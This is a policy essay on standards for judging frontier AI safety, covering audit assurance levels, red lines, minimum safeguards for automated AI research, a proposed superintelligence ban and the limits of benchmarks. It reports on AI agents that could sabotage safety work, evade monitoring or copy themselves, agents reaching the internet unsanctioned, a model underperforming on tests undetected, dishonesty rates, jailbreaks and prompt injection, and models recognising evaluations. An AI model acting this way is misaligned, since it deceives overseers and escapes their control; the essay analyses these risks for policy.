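Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. At the higher levels, they verify more for themselves and examine more of the organization. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2, which involves more confidential access and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.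 AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% illustrates the difference. An auditor doing a limited check might read the company's test records and confirm that they support the figure. One with more access might rerun the test, check that the tested model was the released one, and look for unfavorable results the company had left out. A deeper audit gives people more reason to believe the figure, but it doesn't make the model refuse more requests.

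An assurance level describes confidence in the audit's findings, not the safety of the system. An auditor could establish at AAL-4 that a model is extremely dangerous. People might easily misread "audited at AAL-2" as a safety grade, especially in a company's advertising.

There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the U.S. found problems before release, and developers then fixed them. To avoid the weaknesses of auditing in other industries, the researchers want auditors to disclose financial ties and a new body to check the auditors' work. They also want to prevent companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Several of the researchers work at organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have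 relevant experience but also some professional interest in the demand for audits.

An auditor needs only a clear claim and enough access to verify something like a reported refusal rate, but needs detailed criteria to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Brundage and colleagues consider a meaningful set of safety and security standards critical to auditing, and describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent".

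For now, an auditor would have to rely largely on the company's own policy, applicable regulations and industry practice. An auditor can confirm that executives followed their procedure before judging a risk "acceptable", but can't use that word to decide whether they were right, because it is undefined. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria, which prevents the company from choosing an easy test. But without a common standard, two competent auditors could choose different criteria and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This problem is becoming urgent because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

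### A careful test with no pass mark

Suppose a company follows all 27 agreed practices and publishes an exemplary report. Its model completes 30% of a set of exercises in attacking computer networks. Independent auditors confirm the figure, and the company releases the model. Every statement in the report is true, but nobody has said whether a model that scores 30% is safe to release. Readers who see how careful the testing was may assume that somebody has, so the report could give false assurance even though the test was done properly.

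Supporters of agreeing on measurement first can reply that good reporting practice already guards against this. Under the candidate list in the Delphi study, evaluators would state in advance which decisions a result would inform and which outcomes would lead to which actions, including holding back a release. They would also explain which interpretations the results do not support. If the company had announced it would add safeguards above 20%, it could not easily ignore a score of 30%.

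This is a good answer to the charge that careful testing is just for show. But the 20% would be the company's own pass mark, and a competitor could choose 50% for the same test. The practices would reveal this difference but not resolve it. That would still be an improvement, because readers today often cannot tell whether two companies have run the same test.

A deeper difficulty is that how to measure risk depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. France's institute advises evaluators to begin with the decision the test will inform, and the choice of test does depend on that decision. Ranking ten models by hacking ability requires tasks at many levels of difficulty, while finding out whether one model exceeds the level of a novice requires many tasks near that level. How long testers should search for hidden abilities depends on how bad it would be to miss one, so the estimate of p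 depends partly on D, the harm from passing a dangerous system. Reuel and colleagues likewise describe evaluation as fundamentally value-laden.

Setting the pass mark later could also make it harder to agree on. Once comparable scores exist, every company will know which marks its own models would fail and can argue for a more convenient one. Before then, the parties have less to bargain over, but they also know less about what a score means. One compromise is to agree in advance on how to calculate the mark from the test results. For instance, the parties could decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it outperforms the median novice with internet access, and only then test the novices and the models.

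Waiting for better tests also carries risks. The network of institutes took 20 months from its founding to complete its first guidance, which covers some of the simplest evaluations. Less than two months later, OpenAI released Astra, a model that had met the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities. Developers will keep making release decisions while researchers improve the tests, and they will use their own thresholds if there is no common one.

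Researchers are therefore right that a pass mark needs an agreed test, but they can propose some marks before they have agreed on every test. Regulators could start with provisional marks for the abilities that laboratories can already measure consistently, and set a date to revise them. Where nobody can yet justify a mark, evaluators should still publish their results and state at the top that the test measured an ability and did not establish that the model is safe.

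## The case for a few absolute requirements

Parties can easily bargain over a pass mark, because each can ask for a few points more or less. Some researchers think people could agree more easily on a short list of things that AI systems must never do and steps that developers must never skip, whatever the benefits. The prohibitions are usually called red lines.

The main argument for a few absolute requirements is that people can accept the same prohibition for different reasons. For example, a rule might forbid AI systems from copying themselves to another computer without permission. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control supports the rule because nobody could switch off a copy on an unknown server. A security engineer supports it because a copy outside the company is easier to steal. A company lawyer may support it only because it is unclear who would be liable for what the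 copy does. These people would give very different probabilities of a catastrophe, and they would have to argue about those probabilities before they could agree on a numerical limit on risk.

### The red lines scientists have proposed

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which participants agreed in Beijing that March, contains five red lines.

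| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Wording that needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | "improve", "approval" |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
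| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "able", "serious" |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | "consistently" |

The organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University among the signatories. Hinton and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

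The word "able" matters because it makes the red lines depend on what a system can do. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the model without its safeguards can probably do what the fourth line forbids. OpenAI has therefore probably crossed a red line if "AI system" means the model alone, but it can argue that it has not if the term includes the safeguards.

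The Beijing statement would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. It also recommends that governments register large training runs and make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. According to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a meeting in Venice that September worked on enforcement. Under the resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to make their case to the authorities in their own country.

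In September 2025, a much larger group called for an international agreement on red lines, to be in operation by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa among more than 200 signatories. The call gave examples, such as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, but did not set out what the lines should be, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers seven areas, some of them missing from the Beijing list, such as children's safety and control of critical infrastructure. According to the report, its specific lines had notable support among the participants but not full consensus.

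The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" about the lines, but most scientists who travel to a meeting on extreme risks are already worried about them. The larger 2025 group agreed on less detail, which suggests that people agree more easily on having red lines than on where to put them. The signatures of individual employees also don't commit their employers.

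### AI that improves AI

The line against AI improving AI is especially hard to check because AI systems already help build their successors. Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to a training program, writes the code, runs a test and shows the result to an engineer, who clicks "approve". Nobody could say whether the agent had crossed the line without first defining several terms.

A rule against unapproved self-improvement has to define what counts as an improvement. A new model with higher scores counts, but an agent can also become more capable by writing better instructions for itself, keeping notes or producing training data for another model. The rule needs a baseline and a minimum size of improvement, or every bug fix would count. It has to state whether a person must approve each training run or can approve a month of research at once, and what that person must know beforehand. Since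 the Beijing line requires "assistance" as well as approval, somebody must decide how much of the work people have to do. Inspectors would also need records that could reveal an improvement nobody had approved.

Approval can easily become a formality. Suppose agents propose 400 experiments a day and an engineer spends 30 seconds on each. The engineer would explicitly approve every experiment in 3 hours and 20 minutes but understand very few of them. At 4,000 experiments a day, the same process would take 33 hours, so the laboratory would have to approve them in batches.

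Critics can object that red lines are unenforceable if they are vague and easy to get around if they are precise. If a rule requires approval for every training run above a certain size, a company can divide a large run into several small ones. A fixed limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after, without becoming any less dangerous.

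Supporters can reply that a rule may combine a broad prohibition with precise triggers. The EU's figure of 10^25 operations works this way, since exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Vague wording also hurts developers when they have the burden of proof, which gives them a reason to ask for clearer rules. This reply is fairly good, but regulators would still need criteria for what counts as a convincing demonstration. Some lawmakers have chosen limits that are easier to measure. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill that would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to AI research and delay their use of new models for that research.

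### Four safeguards for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four things that every frontier developer should do, although it acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. The recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government, and the paper's contributors work at institutions including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the American group Redwood Research. This is modest evidence that people from rival countries can agree on requirements more specific than a red line.

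Developers should have two of the safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most of their internal research and engineering. A laboratory reaches that point when removing agents from its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Laboratories are unlikely to test this directly, so Clymer and colleagues suggest indirect indicators, such as how much code agents write and whether they can do tasks that take people weeks.

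One of these two safeguards is that people thoroughly understand how the company trains its systems, tests them and establishes that they are safe. This guards against sabotage by an AI agent whose goals differ from its developers'. The agent might hide dangerous material in training data, falsify safety experiment results, or fail to report another model's bad behavior. Staff should therefore inspect the data and the experimental code, and should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. An auditor could pick a safety test at random and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, or plant sabotaged code and count how often reviewers catch it.

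The other is a set of tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse the company's computers. An agent with access to a lot of computing power could use it for its own research, for example on how to evade monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. Compliance is easier to show here because a company can compare the computing time its machines used with the time people authorized. But if the machines ran for 10 million processor-hours in a month and the company could account for 99% of them, 100,000 hours would remain unexplained. An agent that had taken over the servers might also falsify their logs, so an auditor would want an independent measure, such as electricity use.

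Another useful measure is how quickly a company notices an incident. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. By that account, OpenAI would clearly have failed a rule requiring detection within a day.

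The remaining safeguards should be ready before AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help. Clymer and colleagues define this threshold as agents getting there within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The researchers propose no test for this threshold because they think nobody can specify the evidence in advance, and they are unsure that AI will ever cross it.

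Before then, a developer should be ready to tell its home government quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally. Otherwise dangerous abilities could develop inside a company faster than the government could prepare for them. To check compliance, an inspector could compare the date staff found a problem with the date they reported it. The duty to disclose works only alongside a duty to test, because a company that never looks for risks will have none to report. Clymer and colleagues suggest continuously evaluating internal models and interviewing technical staff.

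The fourth safeguard is security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers and insiders from stealing the software, and to stop an AI system from copying itself to outside computers. A stolen system that can improve itself might become much more dangerous months after the theft. Outside experts could test the security by trying to break in, but their failure would be weak evidence that a government's best hackers would also fail. This level of security would take years to reach.

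The thresholds are meant to aid communication and are not binding. The four safeguards also lack pass criteria, since the paper does not define "thoroughly" or "rapidly". An inspector could use the list to identify a company with no tools for detecting misuse of its computers, but not to judge whether another company's tools were good enough. The list would still be useful as a first minimum, as long as nobody took having the tools as proof that they worked.

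### Whether "safe" means anything without a standard

David Manheim takes the demand for criteria further in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023). Engineers verify a product by checking it against requirements it could fail. For instance, a metal rod rated for a certain load and temperature range fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Testers of language models look for known problems, but they have no specification of what the model must not do or where people must not use it. Manheim concludes that checking a model's safety without a standard is "meaningless", and that a model released without a statement of its safe uses is unsafe.

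Readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that a rod is just as strong whether or not a standard for it exists. Another noted that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, although no standard for bears exists. A third argued that testers' failure to make GPT-4 do dangerous things was some evidence of safety, even without a formal standard.

In reply, Manheim agreed that something can be safe without anyone knowing it, and said that testing models was a great idea. Manheim objected to companies that call a model safe without having stated what would make it unsafe. This narrower claim seems right. A developer who says a model is safe should be able to describe a result that would have shown the opposite. It doesn't follow that every model without a standard is dangerous.

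A harder objection is that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify. A builder knows what load a beam must carry, but people may use a language model for almost anything, so its standard would have to cover almost every kind of harm. Manheim answered that this makes a safety claim harder to support but doesn't excuse making one without an account of the risks. Red lines are another reply, because a prohibition doesn't require a list of permitted uses. A regulator can forbid a model to help design a biological weapon without certifying it for writing poems or running a warehouse. The drawback is that the developer then has to show compliance across every possible use, including those nobody has thought of.

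Another reader warned that developers could also train their models to pass whatever test the standard contains. One suggestion was to call any such rule a "baseline" standard, so that companies could not easily advertise compliance as safety.

### Stopping until an adequate standard exists

If nobody can yet show that a model will stay within set limits, one response is to stop building more powerful ones. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website from the GPT-4 period, compares AI development with carmaking and virus research. Carmakers rate each possible component failure by its severity, how likely it is to cause an accident, and how easily the driver could avoid that accident. The essay argues that nobody can rate the failures of large language models this way, because their abilities are poorly understood and engineers cannot examine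 their parts separately. When biologists don't know how dangerous a virus is, they study it in the most secure type of laboratory until they find out.

The essay concludes that "we should not allow further model development until we meet these criteria". A model would have to be interpretable, meaning that people can predict its behavior from its internal states. It would have to be boundable, meaning that developers can guarantee limits on its behavior even if they cannot predict it exactly, just as anyone can say that a runner will stay below 100 km/h. And it would have to be corrigible, meaning that people can always shut it down or change its goals.

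A draft bill published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call by Hinton, Bengio and others for a narrower halt. They want to prohibit superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a version of this view into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's rules, until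 a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI. They would also need approval before each public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equaled good professionals in many fields and surpassed them in only a few would meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

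The sponsors base part of their case on earlier promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause or stop if safeguards fell behind. In their September announcement, they quote these promises and complain that none of the three companies took meaningful steps to honor them. That is too strong, since OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training in August, though it released the model on the day of the announcement. Some employees of the leading laboratories also support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

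### Bans that reach today's models

The bill would also forbid "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six listed traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Another listed trait is the ability to deceive people, and when testers told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected.

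Supporters can reply that the breadth is deliberate, because a ban that took effect only after superintelligence existed would come too late. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has praised AI's potential for medicine, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the traits. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses the term once without defining it, so a narrower law would have to supply the definitions that the Beijing line lacks.

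### The costs of a halt

A halt delays whatever good the systems would have done, and a halt in one country may let others take the lead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

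The rule for weighing a wrong pass against a wrong failure can show how much the word "alone" matters. The rule assumed that holding back a dangerous system prevents all of the harm D. If developers elsewhere carry on, a halt prevents only a fraction f of it, and it has the lower expected cost when

f × p × D > (1 − p) × S.

In the earlier example, where D was 99 times S, holding a system back was justified if the probability of danger was above 1%. If holding it back prevents only a tenth of the harm, the probability has to be above about 9%.

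The sponsors' answer is to seek agreements with other countries, which the bill would make U.S. policy. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored trying to slow down on similar terms. These statements commit them to little while nobody else has agreed, but they suggest that their objection is to stopping alone. Lawmakers outside the United States have also begun to consider bans. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted one for the UK, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that it is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.

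Even a halt that every country joined would need a standard for ending it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause on advanced AI ends once the new department has staff and clear rules, so a lenient administration could end it by writing weak rules. Hinton, Bengio and others set a condition for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence that is much harder to satisfy, because it requires "broad scientific consensus." If that phrase means what standards bodies mean by consensus, sustained opposition from one important group of scientists could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely.

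## Whether passing a shared test shows that a system is safe

A fixed pass mark on a shared test has practical advantages over a safety case or risk estimate. Software can put thousands of questions to a new model and grade the answers with little human work. Because every model takes the same test, buyers can compare products, and a company that falls short cannot easily argue that it passed.

MLCommons, a consortium known for its tests of computing speed, bases its safety work on the idea that a shared benchmark can accelerate progress. According to its *AI Safety Working Group* page, the speed tests did so by giving engineers a common definition of "faster", and a safety benchmark could do the same for "safer". MLCommons also hopes the results will help buyers choose products and give regulators data for their rules.

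The paper *AILuminate* introduced the first full version of the benchmark. The benchmark consists of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories, from weapons and child sexual exploitation to defamation and financial advice.

MLCommons grades each system against a reference system. In its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which measures resistance to attack, "Very Good" means that a system did somewhat better than the reference. Three systems earned that grade and none earned "Excellent". A buyer can use the grades to find the better-behaved product, but to estimate how much harm a product might cause, the buyer would also need to know how much harm the reference system causes. The railway rule of "at least as good" has the same problem when applied to AI.

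The benchmark's coverage is also limited. In mid-2026 MLCommons offered it in English and French, and the jailbreak test was still a draft. A separate group is developing tests for agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) points out that AILuminate and similar benchmarks test single exchanges, whereas a real attacker can keep the conversation going.

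MLCommons doesn't present a good grade as proof of safety. Its white paper on the jailbreak test describes a benchmark as "an instrument within a larger system". MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* recommends that companies set a target, add a safeguard and run the test again to see whether the safeguard helped. That is a sensible use of a relative score, but a much more modest one than deciding whether to release a model.

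### xAI's two pass marks

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went further and made release depend on fixed numbers. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from an internal set that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. Testers using MASK give a model a reason to lie, then ask about the same matter neutrally. They count a lie when the model's answer under pressure contradicts what it consistently says in the neutral setting.

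The 1-in-20 mark limits the share of test queries that a model answers. If people sent a million similar queries a year to a model just inside the mark, it could answer almost 50,000 of them. The danger would depend on who sent the queries and how far each answer advanced a weapon, but a student's question counts the same as a request for the one step that a weapons program is missing. Researchers can't tell whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax without a threat model that connects the queries to attacks.

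The MASK pass mark is even less closely tied to any particular harm. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports dishonesty rates of 49% and 46% for two versions of the model, so both passed. With 1,000 questions, the 49% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could have been above the 50% limit.

xAI chose MASK because it thinks that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. A critic argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. As an objection to the pass mark, this seems right. A model that lies half the time under pressure may be harmless, while one that lies once a year could be very dangerous if it lies to the people checking its safety.

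One clear benefit of the numbers was that outsiders could see a model fail. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, although it was dishonest in 71.9% of cases on MASK, according to the same critique. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the pass mark had no exception for programming models. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, passed or failed depending on whether reasoning was turned on. Its dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

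Neither number appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which helps with both legitimate research and weapons, but the framework gives no figures for those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on one of the relevant tests, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. xAI's Grok 4.1 card gave a human baseline of 22% for this test, although xAI cautioned that such baselines probably underestimate experts working in their own specialty.

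xAI also changed how it grades MASK and no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 was dishonest in only 1.9% of cases under the new grading. The correction is reasonable, since an actor who plays a liar isn't lying. But a reader cannot tell how much of the fall from 49% came from a more honest model and how much from the new grading. Both old pass marks were poor measures of risk, and an overall judgment can take in more evidence than they did. Outsiders could at least check them, which they cannot do with the judgment.

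### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model passes a test of a dangerous ability by scoring low. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies came to rely on low scores, reasoning that a model that did badly on a biology quiz presumably couldn't help anyone make a bioweapon. This argument weakened as scores rose. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with 79% for human experts.

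Even a very low score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers' methods may have failed to bring the ability out. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Buffer overflows are flaws in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, including a code browser and a debugger. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A regulator that approved any model exploiting less than 10% of the flaws would have approved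 GPT-4 Turbo after the first test and rejected it after the second.

More recent models are still sensitive to how people test them. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers reworded questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among 21 models, the median model could answer at least one other wording of 64% of the questions it had failed. Reasoning effort also affects results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could answer groups of easy questions correctly every time. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so for 8.0% of the groups without reasoning and 44.7% with high reasoning effort.

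Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current methods cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, however thorough the testing. For misuse, they accept that testers may in principle be able to support a weaker claim, because they only have to find more than attackers would. But testers lose the advantage of better access to the model if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

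A standard could ask developers to show that a skilled team, with a stated budget and better access than any likely attacker, failed to get dangerous help from the model. That would be good evidence that amateurs would fail too, but much weaker evidence that governments would, because they can try harder. It would be hardly any evidence that a model acting on its own is safe, because the model may use abilities that no tester found.

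### How many clean trials a low rate takes

Suppose that testers try n times to get past a safeguard and never succeed. If each attempt independently has a chance r of success, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − r)^n. A common convention is to rule out any value of r that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, or equivalently n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

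When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

A system that passes a thousand trials without a failure, as many trials as MASK has questions, could still fail about 0.3% of the time. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 4.7 million. Even at a rate of one in a million, a safeguard that faces ten million harmful requests a year would fail about ten times a year.

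Humanity's First Exam provides an example of how much doubt a perfect score can leave. Several models found at least one right answer in all 136 groups of questions. Kelly and colleagues nevertheless put the lower end of the 95% interval at 97.3%, which means that as many as 2.7% of similar groups could defeat the model completely. (The rule of three gives 2.2%. Their interval is a little wider because it allows for error in both directions.)

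The exam also shows why repeating a question is less informative than asking a new one. Each group contains four versions of one simple task, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 18 models six tries at every version. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, or sixteen times in a row, the five averaged 85.8%.

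Gemini 4 Carbon, one of those five, was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have given sixteen right answers in a row for only 49% of the groups. It did so for 80.5%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. If a safeguard likewise fails on particular requests, a million repetitions of a few thousand prompts provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

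These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong. Counting mugs also has little to do with weapons. But the difference between average and consistent performance still matters for safety tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when the models had to be right every time. An attacker may need a model to help only once, whereas a safeguard has to work every time. A standard should therefore be based on whether any attempt at a dangerous task succeeded and whether a safeguard held on every attempt, neither of which can be determined from an average over single tries.

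### Attackers and changed conditions

The rule of three works only if future requests resemble the ones in the test. Attackers search the internet for methods that have worked, so their requests may differ from those tested. The rule suits medicine bottles better, because children don't look up how to open them and their later attempts roughly resemble those in the test.

Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a safeguard. Testers who tried three million random prompts would have about a 74% chance of finding none that did. Their result would be accurate for random prompts, but an attacker who searches systematically might still find a prompt that works and post it online for anyone to copy.

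Safeguards perform worse under attack. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them did worse against jailbreaks than on the ordinary safety test. xAI's input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology queries, but 20% when testers added a prompt injection (text intended to hijack the system). If the model had answered every query the filter missed, it would have met the 1-in-20 mark only without the attack.

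The choice of attacks can change which of two models appears harder to misuse. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's standard set of attacks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public set. A pass mark on either set alone would be misleading about this.

The effort an attack takes is a more useful measure than a refusal rate, because a regulator can compare it with the resources of likely attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These estimates could still be too high, because somebody may find a cheaper method than the testers did.

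Even when nobody is attacking a system, a good result on one test may not hold under other conditions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests, but 0.30 on a test that asks the model to carry out harmful tasks as an agent. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI also discovered that an error in its settings had limited the refusal results in earlier model cards to English prompts, although the test set contains six languages. Those results therefore gave no evidence about refusals in the other languages, which include Arabic and Russian.

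### Safety scores that rise with ability

A test may also measure something other than safety. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which the models differ most, to reduce these to a single capability score for each model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative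 correlation means that more capable models tend to get worse safety results.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can oversee AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with human preferences | 78.7% |
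| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to a user's wrong suggestion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general capability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that a safety benchmark with a similarly high correlation with general capability is not very distinct from it, and they count only correlations below 40% as low. They define "safetywashing" as presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They found that Google DeepMind had reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with general capability and the benchmark's creators had not intended it to be used that way.

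A safety score that correlates highly with general capability may still be useful, since a model that follows its instructions more accurately may cause fewer accidents. But a pass mark on such a test would tend to reject weak models and approve strong ones. That is close to the opposite of what a standard needs to address deliberate misuse, because a larger model that answers ethics questions better probably also answers questions about viruses better.

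The correlations describe models from 2024, and developers can change them by training for a particular behavior. Grok 4.1 gave in to users' wrong suggestions in 19% to 23% of cases on one sycophancy test. xAI reports 0.04% for the later Grok 4.6, on a different test. Several researchers who worked on *Safetywashing* later created MASK, which they designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Their work probably made the test better, but xAI's use of it shows that a better test can still have an arbitrary pass mark. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This would take little work and let regulators avoid the least suitable tests.

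### Models that recognize a test

The test results so far are a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model may change its behavior, intentionally or not, when it can recognize a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

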